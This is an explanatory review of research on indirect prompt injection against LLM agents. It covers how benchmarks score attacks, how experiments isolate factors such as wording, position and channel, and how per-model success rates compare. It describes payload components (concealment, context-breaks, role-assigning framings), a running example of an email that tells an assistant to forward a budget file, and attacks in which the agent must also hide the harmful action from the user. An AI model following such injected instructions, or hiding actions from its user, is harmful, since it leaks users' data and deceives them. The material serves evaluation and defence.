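# Which properties of tool outputs make LLM agents follow injected instructions

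## What is an injected instruction in a tool output, and when has an agent followed it?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in material that the software will read while it works, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, rather than in the user's message. The attack matters most for agents, which are systems where the model can call tools (functions that search a mailbox, open a document, send a message or move money). The text or data that a tool returns is the tool output, and the attacker's text inside it is the payload. Researchers have tried to find out which properties of the text make some payloads work and others fail. Their results depend on what they count as following an instruction, which different groups have defined quite differently.

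### One run of an agent

For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a colleague, Lena, about Thursday's meeting. The message gives the time and the agenda, but near the end an outsider has inserted a request that the reader forward a budget file to an outside address.

The run starts with a system message, in which the developer sets out the assistant's job, and descriptions of what each tool does and what parameters it takes. The user task comes next. The model responds with a tool call, a structured string that names the email-reading tool and fills in its parameters. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) explains that the surrounding software intercepts this string, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer.

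*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step t the model's context is Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁), where T is the user task and the A's and O's are all earlier actions and observations. The model samples its next action from a distribution conditioned on Hₜ, and the loop ends when an action contains no tool call. The attacker controls only part of one observation, but every later action is conditioned on that observation.

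A chat template, a formatting rule specific to each model, joins all of this text into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that the sequence is divided only by role markers, which are special tokens or tags that label a stretch as system, user, assistant or tool text. The model has no separate input for data. The line about the budget file and the user's request for a summary pass through the same attention mechanism, with different labels in front of them.

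Developers rank the labels by priority. In OpenAI's harmony message format, the order of priority in a conflict is system text, developer text, user text, the model's own output, then tool output. This ranking implies an instruction boundary between text whose instructions the agent may follow and text it should treat only as data. But training creates this boundary, and how closely a model's internal computation matches it is an empirical question. Evertz and colleagues note that no hard mechanism enforces the priority of system prompts.

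Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, dates its latest specification to July 28, 2026. An earlier specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) distinguishes hosts (the LLM applications), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (services that supply context and capabilities), which exchange messages in the JSON-RPC format. With MCP, the makers of a mail service can write one server that any compatible assistant can use. Such protocols standardise how software describes tools, passes parameters and returns results. The model still decides when and how to call a tool, as Evertz and colleagues point out, so Lena's email still arrives as text in the model's input. Whether MCP changes how often injections succeed is a separate, measurable question.

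The example is close to an experiment that Evertz and colleagues ran. They connected two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, to Google Mail and Google Drive and had the user ask for a summary of the latest email. A planted message contained an instruction to fetch a file holding a password and email it out. The attack worked in 99% of 200 attempts. However, the researchers reused a single message and set the models' randomness almost to zero, so the 100 attempts on each model are closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones. In the two failed attempts, the agent used a tool incorrectly.

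### Following, mentioning, refusing and being misled

An agent follows an injected instruction when it carries out the injected task, which in Lena's email means calling the tool that sends the file. After opening the email, the assistant may instead summarise the meeting and leave out the odd request, mention the request in the summary, or openly decline and warn the user. Mentioning the request is arguably the most useful behaviour, since it is part of the email. In all three cases the payload reached the model, but the agent did not follow it.

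Most benchmark designers count an injected instruction as followed only when the agent acts on it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of web agents, explicitly does not count mentioning or reasoning about the instruction as a successful attack, and it counts a purchase attack only once checkout is complete.

The same benchmark separately scores disruption of the user's task, because an agent that refuses to handle the email at all resists the attack but leaves the task undone.

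A large test of DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent framework, shows how much these distinctions matter. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,560 runs on tainted material. By its rule-based scorer, the agent fully carried out the injected task in 5.6% of runs and partly complied in 2.0%, for instance by calling the right tool with a wrong argument. It explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the payload reached the model but had no effect that counted as full or partial compliance.

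Their test also mixed two kinds of goal. Three of the 35 injected tasks only required the agent's answer to contain a certain string, and the other 32 required an action such as sending mail. A judging model rated 35.7% of the text-only runs and 2.5% of the action runs as full successes. Each task was used equally often, so the three text-only tasks account for more than half of all full successes. He et al. exclude text-only manipulation from their definition of the problem.

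Obeying an instruction is harder to distinguish from acting on a falsehood. If the email gives the wrong time for the meeting and the summary repeats it, the email has misled the agent without instructing it to do anything. But a payload can also give a reason instead of a command, such as a claim that company policy requires the budget file to be sent with every meeting notice. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) contains 1,343 attacks that each plant one kind of reason, and scores them by whether a predefined unauthorised deviation appears in an action or output. That criterion is sensible for security, but it means that "attack success" can include cases where the agent was persuaded rather than told to deviate.

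Sometimes the user has authorized the agent to follow instructions in a tool output. He et al. describe a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. If the attacker adds an item, the agent does what the user asked by completing it. They exclude such full delegation but include partial delegation. For example, if a user wants an email sent to Alice when a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, the page may legitimately determine which of them receives it, but an email to Carol still counts as a successful attack.

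### The common test design

Most experiments pair a user task with an injected task and observe what the agent does. Two benchmarks from 2024 made this design standard. One of them, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combines 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 tests. Each test starts as if the agent had already made the right tool call. The agent receives a prepared tool output containing the payload, so it does not have to find the payload itself, and the test evaluates what it does next.

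*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments. The agent chooses its own tools, and the contents of the environment change as it acts. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each user task comes with a known correct sequence of tool calls, which lets the designers put payloads where the agent is likely to read them.

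### How a test decides that the attack worked

AgentDojo compares the state of the environment before and after the run. For Lena's email, such a check would look for a message sent to the outside address with the budget file. InjecAgent checks the tool calls instead. Both methods ignore what the agent merely writes about the payload, which is a major advantage, but a mistake elsewhere in the test can still make their results wrong.

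Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a serious flaw in Agent Security Bench, a widely used test. The benchmark forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any call to them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its tools freely, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. AgentDojo had milder flaws, mostly in how it scored the user's task. For example, one check failed an agent that had sent the right message if it had also sent a second one.

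String matching takes fewer resources, but it can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success when a target string appears in the arguments of any action tool call, and its list of action tools includes web search as well as email. An agent that looked up a suspicious address to check it would count as compromised. Evertz and colleagues search for a secret string in the agent's messages, which would miss a paraphrased or encoded copy. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of the five benchmarks it compares rely mainly on deterministic yes-or-no matching, which it criticises as coarse.

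The third option is to have another language model read the record of the run. A judging model can recognise partial compliance that an exact match misses. Ying and colleagues measured partial compliance at 7.3% with a judging model and 2.0% with a rule. Judging models typically err by reporting success where there was none. Hofer and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge missed no real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against the small model Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Given the judge's overall accuracy of 85.9% on GPT-5, this implies a reported success rate of about 20% where the true rate was near 6%. However, this judge saw only the agent's first response and was used to guide an attack search, so it gave credit for intended actions that the agent did not go on to complete.

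Later papers use stricter prompts for their judge models. The prompt in *Divide and Inject* (2026) does not count merely reading the malicious content as success, and the one in *MetaPI* (2026) excludes any action that matches the legitimate task. Under either rule, a payload that can hijack the agent may also hijack the judge, a concern that led Debenedetti and colleagues to avoid using models as judges.

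Any scorer also needs a baseline with no attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes one because a model sometimes produces the attacker's desired result without an injected instruction. In the email example, the user might have asked the assistant to share the budget file anyway.

### Attack success rate, taken apart

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the agent carries out the injected task. It is a product of three probabilities:

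ASR = P(payload is read) × P(agent attempts the injected task, given that it was read) × P(attempt succeeds)

The first factor is exposure, meaning whether the payload entered the model's input. An invented example shows why the factors matter. Agent A's mail tool returns only a preview of Lena's email, and the agent fetches the full text in a quarter of its runs. Agent B always gets the full text, but in half of its attempts to send the file, it gives the wrong identifier.

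| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Payload read | 25 | 100 |
| Agent tries to send the file | 20 | 40 |
| File goes out | 20 | 20 |
| ASR | 0.25 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 20% | 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% |

A complies twice as often as B after reading the payload, even though the two agents look equally safe. Other things equal, A's ASR would rise to 80% if its mail tool returned whole messages, and B's would rise to 40% if it handled identifiers correctly. To learn which wording makes agents obey, we need the middle factor, which is how often an agent complies once it has read the payload.

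Exposure can change greatly while ASR stays the same. In *SearchInject* (2026), which studies language models that answer from search results, all 104 selected payloads entered the undefended model's context, and a filter cut that to 21. The scorers confirmed no hijack in either condition (48 of 1,248 judgments remained unresolved), so the experiment shows that the filter reduced exposure but can't show whether it reduced compliance. InjecAgent avoids this problem by exposing the agent to the injection in every test. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) lets the agent run and then counts only the injection positions it reached.

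The last factor appears in InjecAgent's data-stealing cases, where the agent must first fetch private data and then send it off. GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of valid runs and completed the second in 97.7% of those, for a total of 31.9%. Mistral-7B and Claude-2 fetched the data about equally often, at 25.0% and 26.5%, but then sent it in 87.8% and 58.1% of those cases, for totals of 20.1% and 14.8%. It is unclear from these rates whether Claude-2 lost track of the task or deliberately stopped.

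An agent may therefore seem to resist an injection when it is only unable to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injection. AgentDojo therefore also runs injected tasks as ordinary user tasks, to see whether the agent can do them. Zhan and colleagues met the same problem while writing their tests, when about 30% of the generated attacker instructions lacked a detail that the tool required, and they fixed these by hand. They also report ASR over valid outputs only, since a garbled reply is neither compliance nor refusal.

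### What researchers use now

Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against further use of figures from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and recommend their own corrected version of AgentDojo. AgentDojo itself is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs it on 13 models, and the US government's data catalogue lists *agentdojo inspect*, a version with added tasks on mass data theft and remote code execution. AgentDojo's older attacks have become much less effective. With fixed injected tasks, *On Task, Off Track* measured single-try success rates between 0.0% and 2.2% on AgentDojo for seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Rates that low make it hard to tell whether one wording works better than another.

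Newer tests use stronger attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using Shade, an attacking model trained by the security company Gray Swan, on 85 recorded agent runs, each replayed from the point of injection. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report warns against comparing its results across models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with human attackers, run with AI companies and with British and American government institutes. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a judging model scored the concealment. If an assistant forwarded the budget file but then told the user, the attack would have failed.

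Dziemian and colleagues divide the competition's 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. The rate is 12.8% if we count only the attempts that participants chose to submit for judging.

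## Which parts of an injection can be varied and measured separately?

A success rate describes a whole attack, not the effect of each part. The request in Lena's email has a tone, a demand and a position near the end of a message. If the assistant sends the budget file, the success rate alone doesn't show which of these mattered. To find out, an experimenter has to change one part and leave the others alone, so a list of the parts helps. Two papers from 2026 provide one, though one paper was written to describe incidents and the other to compare defences.

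### Seven components

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an injection into working parts, as security analysts do with other exploits. Five of the parts are in the text. The carrier is the harmless-looking material around the instruction, such as the note about Thursday's meeting in Lena's email. Concealment is anything that hides the instruction from people or filters, such as white text or an encoding. A context-break is wording or punctuation that makes the user's task look finished, so that whatever follows reads as a new instruction. Lena's email has neither concealment nor a context-break. Privilege escalation means either persuading a model not to refuse or steering an agent into misusing permissions it already has. The email does the latter, since the assistant already has permission to open files and send mail. The fifth part is the demand itself, to send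 the budget file. McHugh uses "payload" for the demand alone, not for the attacker's whole text.

The other two components are the delivery vector, which is how the injected text got in (indirectly, by email), and the return channel, which is how the result gets out (also by email).

McHugh's labels depend on what the attacker wants, not on how the text expresses it. Two phrasings that aim at the same tool call therefore have the same demand, so an experimenter can vary the wording while keeping the demand fixed. But one fragment can fill several roles. For example, a switch into another language can both hide an instruction and act as a context-break, so removing it removes two components at once.

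McHugh doesn't measure success rates and leaves the link between components and success to future work. The evidence that the parts matter comes from older studies. In tests of the HOUYI attack framework, stacked separators worked better than single ones. In tests of ReNeLLM, a jailbreak method, nesting a harmful request in a harmless scenario was enough to get answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 but not from the Llama-2 chat models. These results are weak evidence about tool outputs because they come from old models and text that the attacker typed in directly.

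### Nine dimensions

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that handles it, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. The classification uses nine dimensions, each with two possible values.

| Dimension | Lena's email | A change that would flip the label |
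|---|---|---|
| Source label | Trusted, if the system trusts mail from colleagues | The system trusts no email |
| Fragmentation | One payload | A second email holds half the instruction |
| Visibility | The user can see it | The instruction moves into hidden markup |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands | The attacker encodes it |
| Conditionality | Unconditional | It applies only if the user mentions budgets |
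| Agent state | No lasting change | It asks the assistant to remember a forwarding rule |
| Topic | Unrelated to the meeting | It asks for a false meeting time in the summary |
| Intended effect | Adds an action | It changes only what the summary contains |
| User's task | Preserved | It tells the assistant to skip the summary |

Chang and colleagues built 512 versions of a similar email example, one for each combination of nine two-valued features (2⁹). The versions illustrate what the attacker intends and do not record how agents behaved.

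The scheme includes a dimension if changing it affects which defences can work. Such a change doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to comply. For example, encoding an instruction might get it past a filter but also make the agent less likely to understand it.

Their survey of nine benchmarks found gaps in the evidence on combinations. Taking the dimensions two at a time gives 144 possible pairs of values, and 19 of these appear in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 pairs that combine two less common values, such as a hidden instruction that is also conditional, 15 are missing.

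In a small experiment, another model rewrote 40 attack cases from AgentDojo's workspace environment, none of which had worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the rewriting made each attack conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at content, all at once. The rewriting model could also edit the user's task. Any of these changes could be responsible. The rewriting also changed what counted as success, and getting a wrong figure into a summary may be much easier than getting a file sent.

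### Factors an experiment can set

Neither scheme works as an experimenter's checklist without some rearranging. McHugh treats email, tool output and MCP as alternative values of one field, but an email that an MCP server returns as a tool output is all three. Chang and colleagues have no dimension for tone or claimed authority. Neither scheme has a field for position. For experiments on compliance, it is more useful to sort the parts into seven factors:

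- Channel: the part of the model's input that contains the payload, such as the user message, a tool description or a tool output.
- Wording: tone, claimed authority, stated reasons, and any claim that the user's task is finished.
- Demand: what the payload asks for, including whether it adds to the user's task or replaces it, depends on a condition, or asks for a lasting change to memory.
- Carrier document: the email, web page, spreadsheet or code comment around the payload, and its apparent source.
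- Position: where the payload sits in the document, and which tool call returns it.
- Format: plain text, structured data, hidden markup, an encoding, or imitation role markers.
- Protocol: whether the tool's text reaches the agent through MCP or another interface.

Some testing software lets researchers vary several of these parts separately. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for injection research, has independent components for the wording or structure of the attack, the carrier document and the defence, so a researcher can put any wording in any carrier. Ying and colleagues set the attack method, the carrier and the demand separately in their test of DeepSeek Harness, and offered two ways to make a carrier. Text mode imitates the carrier in plain text, while file mode builds a real calendar entry, spreadsheet or PDF and extracts what the model would see. In file mode, changing the carrier can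 affect whether the payload survives extraction as well as how the model treats it, so the experimenter also has to record whether the model saw the payload.

### Matched payloads

The most direct way to isolate a factor is to use identical text in two conditions. Syed and Yasaei (2026) did this for the channel in *Same Payload, Different Channel*. Within each pair of prompts, the malicious action, the reason given for it and the user's task were byte-for-byte identical. The prompts were meant to differ only in whether the attacker's text appeared in the user's message or in the tool's description or output.

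Syed and Yasaei first compared payloads in tool output, where the model had callable tools, with payloads in the user's message, where it had none. They then added a user-message version with the same tools and scored both sides by the same rule, which reversed the result for some models. Qwen3 Next 80B complied in 41.5% of tool-output trials, 16.0% of user-message trials without tools, and 83.7% of user-message trials with tools. The gap between the first two rates came mostly from whether the model had tools to act with, not from a greater tendency to follow tool output than users.

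They also ran the tasks with the tools available but no payload, and no model made the malicious call. They matched the two versions of each case, but not the sets of cases they used to compare tool descriptions with tool outputs. Those sets contain 50 cases for tool descriptions and 24 for tool outputs, and they differ in style.

Even when the text is identical, a second factor can change along with the one under study and confound the result. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* moved the payload from the first tool output to the second, and the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 20%. But with the payload in the second output, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it. Among runs that did reach the payload, the agent complied in 12 of 18 for the first position and 4 of 7 for the second, so most of the drop occurred because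 fewer runs reached the payload.

Counting only the exposed runs creates another problem, because the runs that get that far may involve different kinds of task. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a study of attacks that plant a false memory for an assistant to act on in a later session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to cause actions, so testing each model on just the memories it had stored would have given Claude a small and unrepresentative sample. The researchers instead tested retrieval and use separately from storage, with balanced samples across models.

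Researchers who can't hold a competing factor fixed can measure it instead. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compares places where an attacker can put text, and checks whether the length of the surrounding file explains the differences. Across 15 files, the correlation between length and the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 was −0.34 (p = 0.22). The paper concludes that length is unlikely to be a major driver. That may be right, but with 15 files a correlation must be roughly 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

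### Changing one part at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one component of an attack and keeps the rest. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) varied how the payload referred to the model and the user. The baseline payload, which called them "the model" and "the user", succeeded 12.69% of the time. Using their correct names raised the success rate by 4.1%, and using wrong names lowered it slightly.

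The same paper also compares whole templates, including one that tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and one that adds a to-do item. Only the first tells the agent to drop what it was doing, so the templates differ in demand as well as tone. The comparison can therefore show which template works best but not why.

The depth study has a better comparison of wordings. Its four versions of each payload differ only in framing, with the same target and required action, and each version had 20 trials. Success ranged from 25% for a neutral request to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role. The paper reports no significant difference, but it tested each version only against the one that claimed authority. Comparing the neutral and new-role versions directly (5 successes against 15) gives p ≈ 0.004 by the same test, and about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible comparisons,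 so framing probably did affect success.

Any such comparison also requires a task on which attack success rates can differ. In *LongPIBench*, all six attack wordings had a 100% success rate on a paper-review task, so that task can't show whether one is better than another. On an email-summary task with a small DeepSeek model, their success rates ranged from 34% to 79%.

The depth study describes its design as factorial, but each of its four experiments varies only one factor. It tested framing only on GPT-4o-mini and only in the first tool output, so we don't know whether framing would matter as much with other models or in later tool outputs. Finding out would require varying framing together with the model or the position.

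### Crossing two factors

A crossed design tests every combination. Suppose we write Lena's planted request in a calm or a forceful tone, and have it either fit alongside the summary or replace it. These compliance rates are invented:

| | Compatible with the user's task | Replaces the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 30% |
| Forceful | 80% | 34% |

In the full table, changing the demand from compatible to replacing lowers the rate by 50 points when the tone is calm and by 46 when it is forceful. Tone makes no difference with a compatible demand, and with a replacing demand the forceful version does 4 points better. A researcher who tests only a calm, compatible request and a forceful, replacing one sees 80% and 34%, and may wrongly attribute the 46-point gap to tone. This mistake is easy to make with real attack templates, because forceful ones often also tell the agent to abandon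 its task.

Now change the last cell from 34% to 70%:

| | Compatible with the user's task | Replaces the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 30% |
| Forceful | 80% | 70% |

Tone still makes no difference when the demand is compatible, but it adds 40 points when the demand replaces the user's task. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size is the difference between the two differences:

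(70 − 30) − (80 − 80) = 40 points

The average effect of tone is 20 points, but neither column shows an effect of that size. A study that used only compatible demands would report that tone doesn't matter.

Interactions take many trials to measure because the estimate combines the noise of four cells. With 100 independent trials per cell, the estimate's standard error is about 9 points in both tables. That is small enough to detect an interaction of 40 points, but not the 4-point one in the original table.

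Averages can hide interactions in real data too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 injection trials on models that process industrial documents, crossing several kinds of payload with six tasks. Average success rates were similar for procurement (62.8%) and predictive maintenance (64.0%). But payloads that aimed to falsify information succeeded in 74% of procurement trials and 97% of maintenance trials. The other payloads must have succeeded more often in procurement for the averages to be so close.

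### Re-running a step with the tool output altered

The designs so far compare rates over many trials, but it is also possible to test whether the tool output caused a single action by an agent. AttriGuard, a defence built by He and colleagues, uses this test. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard queries the same model again with the same user task and earlier actions, but with the tool outputs rewritten so that they are less likely to act as instructions. If the model no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard attributes the call to the tool output and blocks the call.

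They define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the tool outputs on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call given the original outputs, and p₀(c) is its probability when those outputs supply facts but no extra steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of sending the budget file is 60% with Lena's original email and 3% with the rewritten one. The effect is then log(20), or about 3.0. If the user had asked for the file to be sent, the probabilities might be 95% and 90%, and the effect only about 0.05. Commercial models don't usually expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard reruns the step once and checks whether an equivalent call appears. A call with the same tool and the same arguments counts as equivalent. If only the arguments differ, a judging model decides whether the calls are equivalent.

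The earlier actions have to be the same in both runs. If the second run started from the beginning, the agent might open its emails in another order or divide the work differently. These harmless differences would accumulate, and a missing call could no longer be attributed to the tool output.

AttriGuard's rewriting has three cumulative stages, each corresponding to a possible cue. The first turns structured data into ordinary sentences. The second changes direct address into a third-person report, so that a command to forward a file becomes a statement that the text asks for it to be forwarded. The third weakens stated reasons, such as a claim that the task requires the file. Against a strong set of fixed attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, 12.17% succeeded when AttriGuard used only the first stage. None succeeded when it used the first two stages or all three.

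The success rate had already reached zero before the third stage, so it could not fall any further. The results therefore don't establish that direct address matters and stated reasons don't. Separating the effects of the three cues would require testing all eight combinations of cues present and absent.

The rewriting can also remove information that the agent needs. When He and colleagues had the agent work only from rewritten outputs, it completed 61.76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.59% under the normal AttriGuard setup. A tool call may therefore disappear because the rewriting removed a necessary fact rather than an injected instruction. Using the same history in both versions also preserves any influence the payload has already had. If the payload has led the assistant to open the budget file, both histories include that action, and sending the file may look like the natural next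 step in either.

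## Does the same text work better in a tool's output, in its description or in the user's message?

Two papers from 2026 compare channels using matched payloads, and their main findings conflict. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* reports that identical text succeeds slightly more often in outputs than in descriptions on average, and that the riskier channel varies by model. Only Syed and Yasaei also tested the user's message. All ten of their models complied less often when a tool returned the injected text than when the user had pasted it into the conversation.

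An attacker can't always choose where to put the injected text. Whoever tampered with Lena's email controls part of a tool output. To change the mail tool's description, they would need to control the tool itself or a server whose descriptions the agent's framework passes on unchanged.

### Tool text compared with the user's message

Syed and Yasaei tested ten open-weight models with 21 to 671 billion parameters. They called five of them "agent-native", because the developer's model card advertises tool or agent use as a main training goal, and the other five "general". Of their 98 cases, 50 put the payload in a tool's description and 24 put it in a tool's output. The other 24 put it in one tool's description but aimed it at the use of another tool. In the description cases, the attack succeeds if the description gets the agent to call a legitimate tool with arguments that the attacker chose,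 so the agent never has to call the poisoned tool.

Their basic measure is the Safety Asymmetry Score:

SAS = ASR(tool) − ASR(chat)

ASR(tool) is the attack success rate when the payload is in tool text, and ASR(chat) is the rate when the payload is in the user's message and no tools are available. A positive score means the model is easier to attack through its tools.

The trouble with SAS is that a model without tools can only write a reply, and a judging model then has to decide whether the reply went along with the attacker. The second score therefore uses the user-message version with tools:

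SAS_trust = ASR(tool) − ASR(chat with the same tools)

Using the rates given earlier, Qwen3 Next 80B's first score is 41.5 − 16.0 = +25.5 points and its second is 41.5 − 83.7 = −42.2. DeepSeek V3's score also changes sign, from +10.5 to −30.3. Under the second score, only GPT-OSS 120B was clearly easier to attack through tool text, by 10.5 points (95% interval 3 to 18).

The average success rates for the two groups, over all 98 cases, were:

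| Where the payload was | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, no tools | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| User message, tools available | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| Tool description or output | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| System message | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Nowhere | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Making tools available raised compliance with the same user message by 28 points in one group and 24 in the other. For the agent-native models, the increase was more than twice the effect of moving the text from the user's message into tool text. Comparing a model's jailbreak rate in a chat window with its injection rate as an agent therefore mostly measures the effect of the tools.

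The mean SAS_trust was −11.6 points for the agent-native models and −35.8 for the general ones. Both groups complied with tool text about equally often (third row of the table). Nearly all of the 24.2-point gap arises because the agent-native models complied less often when the user made the same request (second row). Syed and Yasaei treat the gap as their main result and describe it as agent-native models discounting tool text much less. That description is arithmetically correct, but the result doesn't show that training a model for agent work makes it more likely to follow instructions from tools.

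It is also unclear how far the gap would hold for other models. The researchers fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, which predicts each run's outcome from the channel, the model group and their interaction, and lets success rates vary by model and case. The interaction was +1.71 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of 1.58 to 1.84. It fell to +1.45 when they let the channel effect vary by model, and model size made little difference.

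These intervals look too narrow. Each combination of channel and group had about 1,470 runs, which would give an interval of roughly ±0.2 even if every run were independent, but the reported interval is ±0.13. The runs aren't independent, because they include three repeats of each case with the models' randomness set to zero. In a cruder test that assigns the ten models' scores to groups at random, the groups differ by at least as much as the actual ones about 8% of the time. Two of the five agent-native models, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 Next 80B, scored as low as general models.

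The system-message condition was meant to show where tool text ranks in priority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a ranking similar to OpenAI's, with system messages above user messages and tool responses last, and no separate level for tool descriptions. In the experiment, the system message beat tool text, consistent with this ranking, but the user's message beat the system message in both groups, contrary to it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites similar earlier work, in which a claim of social authority inside a user message influenced models more than the system role did. A simpler explanation is that models treat text in the user's message as part of the current request.

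The example Syed and Yasaei print for a description case supports this explanation. In the tool version, the description contains an order for the model to change an email's recipient. In the chat version, the user politely asks for the email to go to the other address. A model that complies in the chat version is doing what its user asked, so a 90% compliance rate is unsurprising, and complying is arguably correct. The two versions also give the same instruction and reason in different words, although the researchers say a program enforced a byte-for-byte match.

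The 24 output cases make a fairer comparison. In the printed example, the user in the chat version pastes in the same email and asks for a summary, so in both versions the payload is part of a document that someone else wrote. The versions differ only in whether the user or a tool supplied that document. Over all ten models, the agent carried out the injected task in 250 of 720 runs (34.7%) when the user supplied the document and in 84 of 720 (11.7%) when a tool did. Every model carried out the task more often when the user supplied the document, although for Llama 3.3 70B the difference was only 27 against 24 successes out of 72.

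Some of this drop could occur because the agent reads the text in a tool's output only if it calls the tool, and the paper doesn't report results separately for the runs in which it did. But an agent can hardly summarise the latest email without opening it, so unread text probably doesn't explain a threefold difference. The models do seem to give less weight to instructions that come from a tool.

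### Identical text in outputs and descriptions

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* directly compares injections in tool outputs and tool descriptions, but doesn't test the user's message. Its agents work in AgentDojo's four environments with one tool that the attacker controls. For each pair of user task and injected task, the researchers added the same payload either to this tool's output or to its description. Every payload used the same template, which presents the injected task as an extra step that the agent must complete before the tool will work properly, followed by an instruction to continue with the user's request. The 13 models made 6,830 attempts in total.

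The average success rate was 37.5% in outputs and 31.5% in descriptions. Few of the models were close to both averages:

| Model | Payload in output | Payload in description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
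| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Nine of the 13 models were easier to attack through tool outputs than through descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 narrow the gap between the averages, which are 43.5% for outputs and 27.7% for descriptions when those two models are excluded. The largest differences were in the Slack environment, where GPT-4.1 complied in 96% of trials with the payload in the output and 4% with it in the description. Gemini-3-Flash showed the opposite pattern, complying in 20% of trials with the payload in the output and 98% with it in the description.

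The paper tests this pattern by fitting two logistic regressions to all the attempts. Both include the effects of the model, channel, environment and injected task, but only the second lets the effect of the channel differ between models. The second regression fits far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036 for 12 extra parameters), so no single adjustment for channel would work for every model. The channel isn't the main source of variation, though, because models differed even more in which injected tasks they carried out.

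A benchmark that tests only one channel can't rank models by safety. When the researchers moved the payload from outputs to descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Half would be expected to change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on outputs barely predicted its rank on descriptions. Some of these reversals involve models with nearly equal scores, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs would swap if the same test were run again. But only two models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, scored below 10% on outputs, and neither stayed below 10% on descriptions.

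Training is a plausible reason why two models that resist instructions in tool outputs so well follow them in descriptions. Tool outputs are the best-known route for injections, so developers may have taught these models to distrust them. A description legitimately tells the model how to use a tool, and a model that ignored descriptions would use its tools badly. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Qwen3.5-Flash is evidence against explaining the difference only by how recent a model is, because its identifier carries a February date, yet it was easier to attack through outputs.

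Despite its 0.0%, GPT-5.4 did follow some injected instructions in files in the coding tasks of *Where You Inject Matters*. It followed them 2.6 times as often in README and to-do files as in code or data files, so the rate for "tool outputs" is an average over quite different kinds of text.

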